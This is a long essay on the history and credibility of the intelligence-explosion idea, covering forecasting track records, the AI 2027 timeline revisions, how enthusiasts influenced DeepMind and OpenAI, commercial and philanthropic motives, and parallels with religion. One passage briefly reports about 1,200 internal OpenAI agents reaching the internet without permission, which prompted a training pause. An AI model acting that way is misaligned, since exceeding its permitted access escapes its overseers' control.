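Famous forecasts may not be typical. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 257 predictions about AI, going back to the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine about as capable as a person. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, taking the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range.

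Armstrong and Sotala used the dates to test two popular theories. According to one, the "Maes–Garreau law", forecasters expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. If the law were true, people of thirty would also put AI about fifty years away and people of seventy perhaps fifteen. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later analysis of the same collection, found practically no correlation between age and the predicted wait (r = −0.017). Fear of death may influence some forecasters, but it doesn't explain the general pattern.

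The old joke that AI is always twenty years away describes the predictions better. About 36% of them put AI 16 to 25 years away, and the 15 that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Twenty years is convenient for a forecaster because it is near enough to make the work seem important and far enough away that few people will remember the prediction when it falls due.

Armstrong and Sotala's third conclusion, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had misread a spreadsheet column, and they agreed. The column recorded how someone had arrived at a prediction, for example by appealing to expert authority, not whether they were an expert. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil were among five people who appeared in both groups.

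When Armstrong then sorted the forecasters properly, 54% of predictions by researchers who worked on artificial general intelligence fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% by futurists, 27% by other AI researchers and 13% by everyone else. So occupation did matter, and the people most committed to human-level machines were the most likely to expect them fairly soon. They may have chosen that work because they were optimistic, or become optimistic because they did it. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", which is a good reason not to rely on the exact figures.

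The collection also contained duplicates, survey results and entries that weren't really about general AI. AI Impacts removed these, added some missing predictions, and ended up with 65. It found that people who announced a date in public chose one about a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* suggests this is because few people go to the trouble of writing a book unless they badly want to promote its message. Researchers who expected nothing for a century had little to announce. When Donald Michie polled computer scientists in the early 1970s, most did not expect human-level machines for decades, and they were right. The list of failed predictions therefore makes the field look more foolish than it was.

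A predicted date can keep receding for a good reason. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that comes from steady work, which people can predict fairly well, from progress that depends on a new idea, which they can't. A radioactive atom with a half-life of twenty years has an even chance of decaying in the next twenty years, however long it has already survived. An observer can therefore give the same forecast every year until it decays and be right each time. If human-level AI depended on a discovery that could come at any moment, "about twenty years" might have been a sensible forecast in both 1970 and 1990.

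That defence doesn't work for anyone who based a forecast on the growth of computing power, because the predicted date should get closer every year. Vinge and Kurzweil relied largely on hardware, and both kept their dates fixed. The joke therefore applies more to the field than to them, and much of the effect came from new people joining the debate with new dates.

### What a missed date disproves

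A forecast of an intelligence explosion makes claims about how it would work and when it will start. When the date passes, the forecaster can give up the claim about timing and keep the one about how it would work. The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did this in an explanation of its work. It wrote that it "doesn't know exactly when the intelligence explosion will occur" and that AI probably needed new insights, not just faster chips. This was a reasonable correction of Yudkowsky's early timetable, but it also left critics with no date to check.

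This can look like cheating, and sometimes it is, but Good's claim is conditional, so the passage of time alone cannot test it. If a chemist claims that a mixture will explode at 300 degrees and expects the laboratory to get it that hot, but the laboratory never heats it past 100, the chemist was too optimistic about the heating. The mixture may or may not be explosive. Similarly, for sixty years no machine could do AI research as well as people, so the failed forecasts were all wrong about when such a machine would arrive, and they did not test what would happen once it did.

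A missed date should still reduce confidence somewhat. Suppose that in 1965 someone gave a 50% chance to an explosion before 2001, 40% to a later one and 10% to none at all. If none has happened by the end of 2000, the last two possibilities remain, and their chances rise to 80% and 20%. This person's doubt has doubled, but they still think an explosion is likely. If they put half of the remaining 80% before 2030 and that date also passes, the chance of "never" rises to a third. A believer who reasons correctly can still believe after several misses but should become less sure after each one. Critics can fairly object to forecasters who set a new date as confidently as they set the old one.

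Distant forecasts also take longer to test. Good lived until 2009, long enough to see his predicted date pass, but nearly everyone who hears a forecast for 2100 will die before then. Vinge, however, described signs that would appear much earlier if he was wrong. In 1993 he wrote that hardware improvements might level off in the early 2000s because machines would be unable to automate the design work needed for further progress. By 2003 he thought the strongest objection was that software might not keep up with hardware. He proposed a half-serious law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If that were true, making a computer a million times more powerful would add only twice as much effectiveness as making it a thousand times more powerful.

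### Festinger's flying saucers

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is a famous psychological account of how believers respond when a prophecy fails. It describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a woman from the Chicago suburbs who predicted a great flood for 21 December 1954 and promised her followers that flying saucers would rescue them. Some of them gave up jobs and possessions. According to the book, when neither the flood nor the saucers appeared, Martin announced that the group's faith had saved the world, and members who had avoided reporters began telephoning them. Festinger argued that the followers had sacrificed too much to admit a mistake, and that winning converts would help them feel they had been right.

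Later research has cast doubt on the original story behind this explanation for the singularity's survival. In 1962 Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden reported on a religious group that spent 42 days in fallout shelters waiting for a nuclear attack. Its members kept their faith but did not seek converts. In 2025 Thomas Kelly published a study of newly opened papers from Festinger's archive. He found that Martin's group had sought converts well before the predicted date, and that afterwards she recanted and the group fell apart. The researchers had joined the group under false pretences and influenced what happened. Riecken had even posed as a spiritual authority.

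Festinger's theory would fit the singularity poorly even if his account of the group were accurate. It requires a prediction so specific that believers can't deny its failure. Good gave odds and Vinge gave a range of 25 years, so there was no single day on which their predictions clearly failed. The forecasters also reacted in different ways, and none of them claimed that the singularity had secretly happened. Moravec redid his calculations, Yudkowsky disowned his early work, and the Singularity Institute stopped giving a date.

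A weaker and more plausible version of the theory is that people who have built a career or reputation on an idea are slow to abandon it, and that friends who share the idea make it easier to keep. This applies to most beliefs, including those of people who dismiss the singularity.

### The sceptics' record

The sceptics have been right so far on the central question. Anyone who bet in 1965, 1985 or 2005 that superhuman machines would not arrive within twenty years would have won. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in the 1960s that early successes in AI would not carry over to harder problems, and for several decades they mostly didn't. He is one of the five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014).

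Sceptics have done worse when they named something that a machine would not do. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and want to talk about poetry. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997. That year the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, but it took only nineteen.

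Sceptics' mistakes came faster after large language models arrived. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Within about a year, chatbots were answering correctly when asked what happens to the object. In March 2022, a year before OpenAI released GPT-4, the psychologist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He was right that such models would keep making things up, but they also continued to improve.

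Critics can object that these examples are hand-picked, just like the believers' worst forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament is better evidence, because participants gave probabilities for questions that someone else had chosen. Superforecasters, who had exceptional records in earlier contests, gave an average 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Specialists in the tournament's subjects gave it 8.6%. In July 2025, AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard.

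One event forecast at 2.3% could be bad luck, but the tournament also asked how well AI would do on three standard tests, in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four questions, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists gave them 24.6%. The four results are not independent, because they all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. Still, they suggest that skill at forecasting world affairs, where people tend to do well by expecting little to change, was a poor guide to AI.

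Enthusiasts' forecasts were more accurate, but still poor. A few months before the tournament, Yudkowsky had put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 at 16% or more, and Paul Christiano, a researcher who expected smoother progress, had put it at 8%. A medal doesn't amount to an intelligence explosion, so someone who was badly wrong about a mathematics competition could still be right that machines won't improve themselves without limit. But sceptics who bring up enthusiasts' failed predictions must now expect to be reminded of their own.

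### AI 2027 and its moving dates

The best recent test of whether believers respond to evidence comes from a small group called the AI Futures Project. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over programming at the leading company early in 2027, which leads to superintelligence by the end of that year.

The group considered 2027 the single most likely year, but many readers took it as the central estimate. Its members' medians, the dates by which they gave an even chance of the event happening, were somewhat later. The difference matters when a forecast has a long tail, because a person could give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still expect to be waiting in 2029.

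In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. At that rate, the move from automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By February the group had also built a new forecasting model, in which Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" was late 2029. An automated coder is AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

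In 2026 the predicted dates moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder forward to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made only a slight change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They admitted that their main method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knew how long a task an AI had to complete to count as an automated coder, and they added other ways to estimate the date. By July, a preliminary analysis of newer data had put progress at about 75% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, up from 65%.

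The largest jump came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasts changed mainly because METR, which measures AI abilities, had estimated how much AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic.

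Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collected the reactions of other commentators, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expected superintelligence by 2030. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, told readers of the military news site *Defense One* that superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year.

The group moved its forecast from 2027 to 2029 when progress was slow and back to 2027 when progress was fast, and gave reasons each time. It also published a report showing that events were running at two-thirds of the speed it had predicted, which people defending a claim that can't fail don't usually do. In November its members acknowledged that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to so much acceleration by that month, and they tried to find out what was wrong with the model.

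The size of the jump is more worrying. If a single estimate can move a forecast by more than a year in three months, the forecast was not very firm before, and another estimate could move it back. Tadepalli (2026), who had endorsed the METR finding a little earlier, thinks people are changing their minds too quickly. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, he argues that the finding is evidence only about the automation of AI research. Systems that beat the best experts at nearly everything might also need data from other fields, which could take much longer to collect, and METR had not studied this.

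Some of the November forecasts will be easier to judge than others. They put the chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%, which is so close to even that neither outcome would be strong evidence against the estimate. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher is bolder. It explicitly assumes that neither governments nor the leading companies deliberately slow development. If that holds and the companies still depend on their human researchers at the end of 2027, the forecast will have failed. Good's argument would survive that failure, as it survived the others. It would be much weaker if the forecast came true and AI systems took over the research, but progress went no faster than before.

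## Who carried the idea from fiction into the laboratories?

A fairly small group of enthusiasts carried the idea of an intelligence explosion from science fiction into AI companies. Several of them met on a mailing list in the 1990s. They later started an institute, a series of conferences and a website, through which they reached the people who founded and financed DeepMind and OpenAI. Most established AI researchers remained sceptical, but some of the most eminent have since changed their minds.

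The belief in an intelligence explosion is older than the companies that now raise billions of dollars by promising superintelligence, and some of their founders held it before they had anything to sell. Money has helped to spread the idea, but the profit motive doesn't fully explain why it persists.

### Novels and a mailing list

Vinge encountered the problem of writing about an unforeseeable future early in his career. In 1966 he published a story about a chimpanzee with a computer-enhanced mind, then proposed a sequel about a person with the same enhancement. His editor, John W. Campbell, replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. In the novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge avoided the problem by having his characters miss what happened. They are sealed off from time, emerge to find the Earth almost empty, and argue about whether humanity passed through a singularity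 or died out.

Some AI researchers took an interest in such stories. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, wrote an afterword to Vinge's novella *True Names*. Ideas also moved from research into fiction when Good advised the director Stanley Kubrick on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

The Extropians turned these ideas into a cause. They were a loose group of technological optimists who hoped to live indefinitely, copy their minds into computers and settle space. Max More and Tom Morrow launched the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, and a mailing list followed in 1991. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson all took part in it. They didn't all agree about the singularity. Hanson doubted that one machine could suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else, and in 1998 he organised a critical discussion of Vinge's idea.

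### An institute, a summit and a website

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who provided much of the early money. Its original purpose was to bring about the singularity sooner. Within a few years Yudkowsky had decided that a superintelligence would be dangerous unless its makers designed it very carefully, and the institute turned to that problem instead.

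In 2006 the institute helped organise the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford University. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, supported the summits and became an important donor to the institute. The speakers that year included Kurzweil and Bostrom, and two critics, Hofstadter and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. Holding the event at Stanford, with critics on the programme, made the subject look more like a serious academic question.

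Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in 2008. It sold short courses about fast-moving technologies from a NASA site in Silicon Valley, and wasn't a university in the usual sense. In 2012 it bought the Singularity Summit and the "Singularity" name from Yudkowsky's institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

LessWrong, a website Yudkowsky started in 2009, probably had more influence on researchers. Most of his essays there were about how to reason well, and only some were about AI. They attracted readers who enjoyed following an argument to a strange conclusion, and some of those readers went on to work on AI safety.

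### DeepMind, OpenAI and Bostrom's book

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that one of Kurzweil's books had persuaded him in about 2001 to expect human-level AI by the late 2020s. He called his doctoral thesis *Machine Super Intelligence*, and a Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute gave him a $10,000 prize for his work.

In 2010 Legg and Demis Hassabis, who were starting DeepMind, spoke at the Singularity Summit. Hassabis has recalled in interviews that he wanted to meet Thiel there. At a party at Thiel's house, he talked about chess, not his company, to stand out from others seeking money. It worked, and Thiel's fund became one of DeepMind's first investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had become worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky, also invested. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

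Fear of superhuman AI played a larger part in the founding of OpenAI. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in the summer of 2014, and Elon Musk soon recommended it on Twitter, adding that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, praised the book on his blog and wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he emailed Musk to say that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email became public when Musk later sued OpenAI. Altman and Musk announced OpenAI in December 2015, with themselves as co-chairmen.

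In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got "many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman has first-hand knowledge of OpenAI's founding but not of DeepMind's. He may also have been teasing, since Yudkowsky thinks such companies are likely to kill everyone. But his account matches what Hassabis remembers and what Altman himself wrote in 2015.

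The singularity enthusiasts helped put people who already believed in superintelligence in charge of two of the leading laboratories, but they didn't create modern AI. Google started its own deep-learning team, Google Brain, in 2011, and one of its founders, Andrew Ng, later compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Large companies would have invested in neural networks anyway once the networks worked well.

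### The experts' panel of 2009

By 2008 the public was interested enough in the singularity that the field's main professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), responded. Its president, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI said the panel's task was to consider "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". One member, Thomas Dietterich, wrote six years later that nobody could rule out an intelligence explosion.

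After several months of email and telephone discussions, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the safety of altering genes. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", as well as about a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The members thought that the public, futurists and science-fiction writers dwelt on such outcomes and overlooked more ordinary opportunities and problems.

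The report contains no argument against Good's loop. The closest thing to one is its remark that biologists in 1975 had faced a sudden new power to modify genes, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", at a speed AI scientists openly found a little disappointing. That slow pace was a good reason to think that machines able to do AI research were a long way off, but it had no bearing on what would happen once they existed.

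The panel didn't dismiss the subject altogether. Some members wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish several kinds, so that technical work could show how likely each was. The panel also saw value in ways to check how complex systems might behave. It foresaw some nearer dangers quite well, including malicious software that would learn about its victims and then secretly act against them.

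But the report also suggested telling people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely, and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. That made it useful to anyone who wanted to cite expert opinion against the singularity, but it also brought the idea further into academic discussion. The 2012 collection *Singularity Hypotheses* reprinted the report as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012), with a commentary predicting that more and more people would join the endeavour, "mostly for happy reasons".

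*A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes how reactions to the panel's findings also prompted Horvitz to design the One Hundred Year Study on AI. The study has a new group of experts reassess the field about every five years for at least a century.

### How Horvitz's position changed

Horvitz was still reassuring people in January 2015, a few weeks after Hawking had warned that AI could end the human race. Asked about losing control of intelligent machines, he said, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen" (BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief*). City AM's *There is nothing to fear from the rise of artificial intelligence* contrasted his view with that of Musk, who had likened developing AI to summoning a demon. Within days, according to The Robot Report, Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates agreed with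 Musk and said he didn't understand why some people were not concerned.

Horvitz always had some concern about the dangers of AI. As The Spinoff points out, he signed a 2015 open letter in favour of "robust and beneficial" AI, along with Hawking, Musk and Legg. He worried more about people misusing AI than about humans losing control of it.

Yet in September 2026 Horvitz co-wrote GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to invent the methods behind today's AI, and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of learning by trial and error. Two other authors, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, hold senior positions at companies that might start such an explosion. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, the economist Anton Korinek and Dawn Song, who is both a professor at Berkeley and a vice president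 at Meta, also contributed. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that the authors wrote in a personal capacity and that the paper came from a programme at the University of Cambridge.

Horvitz's writing and remarks in the years between suggest why he changed his position. In *A Moment in Time for AI*, Horvitz (2024) observed that neural networks were gaining abilities faster than scientists were coming to understand how they worked. In June 2026 he and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, warned that AI was moving beyond human comprehension, especially as it began to design and improve itself (OECD, *Experts Warn of AI Systems Evolving Beyond Human Understanding*, 2026). *Researchers warn advanced AI agents are quietly creating a knowledge gap* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported Horvitz's view that people had less and less time left to understand it.

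He seems to have been responding to what AI systems could do rather than to a new theoretical argument. That would make sense, because the 2009 panel's confidence had rested largely on slow progress. But this explanation leaves open when he stopped thinking an explosion unlikely and how likely he thinks it is now. As recently as February 2026, he told an audience at Stanford that society would take decades to absorb AI, as it had with steam power and electricity. One student welcomed the talk as a change from Silicon Valley's alarmism (The Stanford Daily's *Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence* (2026)).

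The change is also smaller than it might seem from the two documents. Olson reports that the 2026 paper describes an explosion as far from certain and lists obstacles such as limited computing power and slow training runs. The documents differ most in their advice. The 2009 panel recommended reassuring the public, while the 2026 paper advises heads of government to prepare.

### When is it reasonable to follow famous believers?

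A Nobel laureate's warning gets news coverage that the same warning from an unknown programmer would not. When famous people speak up, it also becomes safer for others to do so. A PhD student who fears sounding like a crackpot can cite Hinton, and an official can commission a study without looking foolish. Anthropologists call the tendency to copy successful people "prestige bias". It often works well, because successful people tend to know useful things, but admirers may also copy them on subjects outside their expertise.

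An endorsement is evidence only if the person would have been less likely to give it had the claim been false. Suppose that experts are three times as likely to endorse a claim if it is true as if it is false, and that they reach their opinions separately. Someone who initially gives the claim a 10% chance should then raise that to 25% after one endorsement, 50% after two and 75% after three. If the second and third experts merely trusted the first, the figure should stay at 25%.

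The early endorsements of the singularity were not independent. Musk and Altman had both read Bostrom, Tallinn had read Yudkowsky, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky had discussed the subject on the same mailing list. Their agreement was therefore much weaker evidence than five independent endorsements would have been. The signatures on a joint paper are not independent either, because the signatories agreed to endorse the same text. An organiser with thousands of eminent researchers to choose from could find twenty-two signatories for many different claims.

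An endorsement from a former sceptic is more informative than one from a long-standing believer. Kurzweil had predicted the singularity for decades and would presumably have endorsed the idea in 2026 whatever happened. Horvitz had chaired a sceptical panel and then publicly rejected the idea of a loss of control, so his decision to sign suggests that something changed his mind.

The question also requires more than expertise in AI. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disputes about whether human-level AI would transform society are mainly philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, not about the technology itself. If so, Hinton's knowledge of neural networks gives him less of an advantage than his fame suggests, and an economist who studies growth may be just as worth hearing. Hawking was an expert in neither AI nor technological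 change. Fisher and Severini's argument goes a little too far when applied to the feedback loop, since someone who trains AI systems knows things about their limits that a historian doesn't.

The views of eminent believers can also differ widely from those of their field. In 2025 AAAI, the society whose panel had been sceptical in 2009, asked 475 AI researchers whether scaling up current approaches would produce general intelligence. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. Doubting that scaling will be enough isn't the same as rejecting an intelligence explosion, which could come from new methods.

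It is reasonable for outsiders to take the idea seriously because people like Hinton, Bengio and Horvitz do, but not to take a date or a probability from them on trust. The people with the best view of the evidence, such as Pachocki and Clark, also work for companies with a great deal of money at stake.

### Do companies promote the idea for profit?

Companies have a commercial reason to promote the idea. A company that may be about to build the last invention people will ever need to make is worth more than one that sells a useful writing assistant. Even a warning that a product might destroy the world can work as an advertisement, because it implies that the product is powerful.

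There is good evidence that the idea helps companies raise money. Safe Superintelligence, a company co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised money in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, although it had no product. In a 2023 pitch to investors, Anthropic used an argument close to Good's loop as a reason to invest quickly, suggesting that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

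Superintelligence has also become a stated corporate goal. When Microsoft set up a superintelligence team in November 2025, Fortune (2025) called it the latest company to rebrand its AI work in this way, and said the term was for now "better marketing than science". Mustafa Suleyman, who leads the team, said better performance would come from recursive self-improvement and that Microsoft was pursuing it too (Axios, *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, 2025). In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI asked how anyone could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than people, and admitted that "we simply don't know what might emerge".

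That admission doesn't sound much like advertising, but a company can also benefit by appearing responsible and influencing the rules that apply to it. If governments allow only licensed companies to build the most advanced systems, small rivals may not be able to afford the licence. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends rules to its own advantage. On 8 December 2026 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, urged Congress to pass AI safety legislation, and CNA's *Microsoft sounds alarm on AI risks, urges self-improvement limits* (2026) reported the company's call for limits on AI that improves itself. Common Dreams' *Top Microsoft Exec Says ‘World Capitals Will Soon Be Outrun’* (2026) contrasted this with Microsoft's lobbying against some state AI rules and its own work on superintelligence. Limits that slow every company might also benefit one that started late.

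The history is evidence against profit as the main explanation. Good, Vinge and the Extropians had no AI products. Legg named AI as his greatest worry for the century in a 2011 interview for LessWrong, when DeepMind was a tiny, little-known company. Altman published his fears ten months before OpenAI was announced. People who believed in superintelligence founded companies to build it, so in these cases the belief helped create the commercial interest. Musk fits this account less well, because he was investing in AI while he warned about it. News Sniffer's archive of a January 2015 article names him and Mark Zuckerberg among the backers of Vicarious, which aimed to build a computer that could think like a person. Musk has said he invested in such companies to keep an eye on them.

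Some people have also given up money or position to issue warnings. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. His group, the AI Futures Project, now wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Semafor reports that the group favours a temporary pause on the most advanced research, agreed between the United States and China. A company trying to impress its investors would be unlikely to want such a pause. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, accepts in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* that companies have a reason to exaggerate, but points out that Hinton and Bengio also think superintelligence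 could come within a few years.

Requests for regulation from inside the industry are weaker evidence, because the people making them give up so little. *Pacing the Frontier*, which now has 1,386 signatories, asks for tools to slow automated AI development but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Sutskever wrote in support of it that the power of future AI would require "unprecedented measures", but his company exists to build superintelligence. A company gives up more when it stops work. Stan reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after about 1,200 of its internal AI agents reached the internet without permission.

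An executive can also sell self-improvement while dismissing the danger. Richard Socher runs Recursive, a $4.65 billion start-up that is trying to get AI to build better AI. In *Richard Socher's startup is teaching AI to build itself*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that he rejects "very elaborate, very creative sci-fi scenarios" in which this ends in disaster. His position is probably the most convenient one for a business, since it promises investors an intelligence explosion without giving regulators a reason to worry. If profit were the only motive, more executives would talk like Socher instead of warning about extinction.

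When Clark published his lecture to the IMF, he wrote that he was both a narrator of what was happening in AI and one of the people behind it, and that he was trying to be clear about his own "culpability". Even if someone in that position is sincere, self-interest can make it easier for him to believe that his work is the most important in the world.

### The philanthropists

Individual donors and foundations have also provided money. In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which used it to fund research on keeping AI safe. The institute later received a gift of cryptocurrency that it valued at about $665 million. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, promised OpenAI $30 million. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017) credited Bostrom and his allies with attracting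 attention and money to AI more generally, citing the new Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge as an example.

Donors don't need their grants to earn a profit, but their funding affects which ideas survive. A researcher who thinks an intelligence explosion is plausible can now make a career of studying it, while someone who thinks it silly will usually work on something else. Believers may therefore make up a larger share of the people publishing on the subject than of experts in general. *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, an enthusiastic review of Forethought's work, shows how this can happen. The reviewer praises the organisation's staff, one of whom had come from Open Philanthropy, and hopes that Forethought will "also hire me".

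Some donors have also invested in the field. Tallinn and Moskovitz both put money into Anthropic, so their charitable and financial interests are hard to separate. But philanthropy has also paid for work that makes the idea easier to test, such as surveys of researchers and estimates of the returns to research. Not all the money goes to believers. Horvitz and his wife funded the One Hundred Year Study, whose first report, in 2016, found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind.

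### What sceptics stand to gain

Sceptics can have interests too. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* presents a 2018 paper by Seth Baum, who distinguished scepticism that aims to find the truth from scepticism with other aims. His model for the second kind was the tobacco industry. From the 1950s, cigarette companies could delay regulation without proving that smoking was safe, as long as they persuaded the public and politicians that scientists hadn't settled the matter. Other industries later took the same approach to acid rain and global warming.

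Baum found no comparable campaign about superintelligence in 2018 and thought that most of the debate was honest, but he did see hints of other motives. Some academics had a reason to play down grand predictions, because such predictions had hurt the field before. In 1973 a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government's research council to cut its support for AI, and another slump followed the excitement of the 1980s. Researchers who remembered these "AI winters" might reasonably fear that talk of superintelligence would bring on a third. That fear may also have influenced the AAAI panel, though there is no sign of this in its report.

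Executives had a more direct interest in scepticism. Baum named Zuckerberg and Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of Google's parent company, as leaders who had expressed scepticism while their companies were developing AI. If people believed that software was always safe, governments would have less reason to regulate it. But a survey of 45 projects aiming at general intelligence had found only two that dismissed concerns about its risks. Baum also noted that a company could instead express concern to look responsible, much as polluting companies advertise their concern for the environment.

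In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Marc Andreessen, one of the firm's founders, had argued in 2023 that fear of AI killing people was a basic mistake about what AI is. He compared people who warn about AI to the supporters of Prohibition in the United States, some of whom were sincere Baptists and others bootleggers who stood to profit. The comparison is good, but it applies equally to his own side, which includes both honest doubters and investors who would lose money if governments slowed AI down.

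Baum's institute studies catastrophic risks, including those from superintelligence, so he has a stake in people taking them seriously. But his best point doesn't depend on his motives. Many of the people who know most about advanced AI are the ones who build it, which he compared to leaving the study of lung cancer to the agronomists who grow tobacco. Doctors, by contrast, could investigate smoking without working for a cigarette company. As a partial remedy, the September 2026 paper proposes requiring companies to report how much of their AI research they have automated and to accept auditors inside their laboratories. Outside believers and sceptics could then debate figures that the companies had not chosen to release.

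## Is belief in the singularity a kind of religion?

Some versions of the belief come close to religion. Kurzweil looks forward to eternal life, the return of the dead and a universe filled with intelligence, and he has called his work a "spiritual quest". But Good's argument contains no promise of salvation, and neither does a forecast that AI will make research ten times faster.

Critics who call the belief a religion may mean that believers borrow their imagery from Christianity, that they have no evidence, that they behave like a sect, or that they want to escape death. Any of these could be true without the others.

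### The pattern of an apocalypse

Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, has made one of the most detailed comparisons. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he found three main elements in early Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world. Believers feel out of place in the world as it is, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. He found the same elements in popular books about robots and AI, mainly two by Moravec and two by Kurzweil, which he compared with ancient works such as the Book of Revelation. The table adds Good's argument, which was not among those texts.

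| | Ancient apocalypse | Moravec and Kurzweil | Good's argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies limit minds, then die | Nothing in particular |
| What brings the change | God, according to his plan | Unstoppable technological evolution | A machine that designs better machines |
| What happens to people | They receive angelic bodies | They copy their minds into machines | Machines leave them far behind |
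| What happens to the dead | They rise again | Machines recreate them | Not part of the argument |
| What comes afterwards | An eternal kingdom without evil | A universe turned into thinking matter | Depends on whether people keep control |

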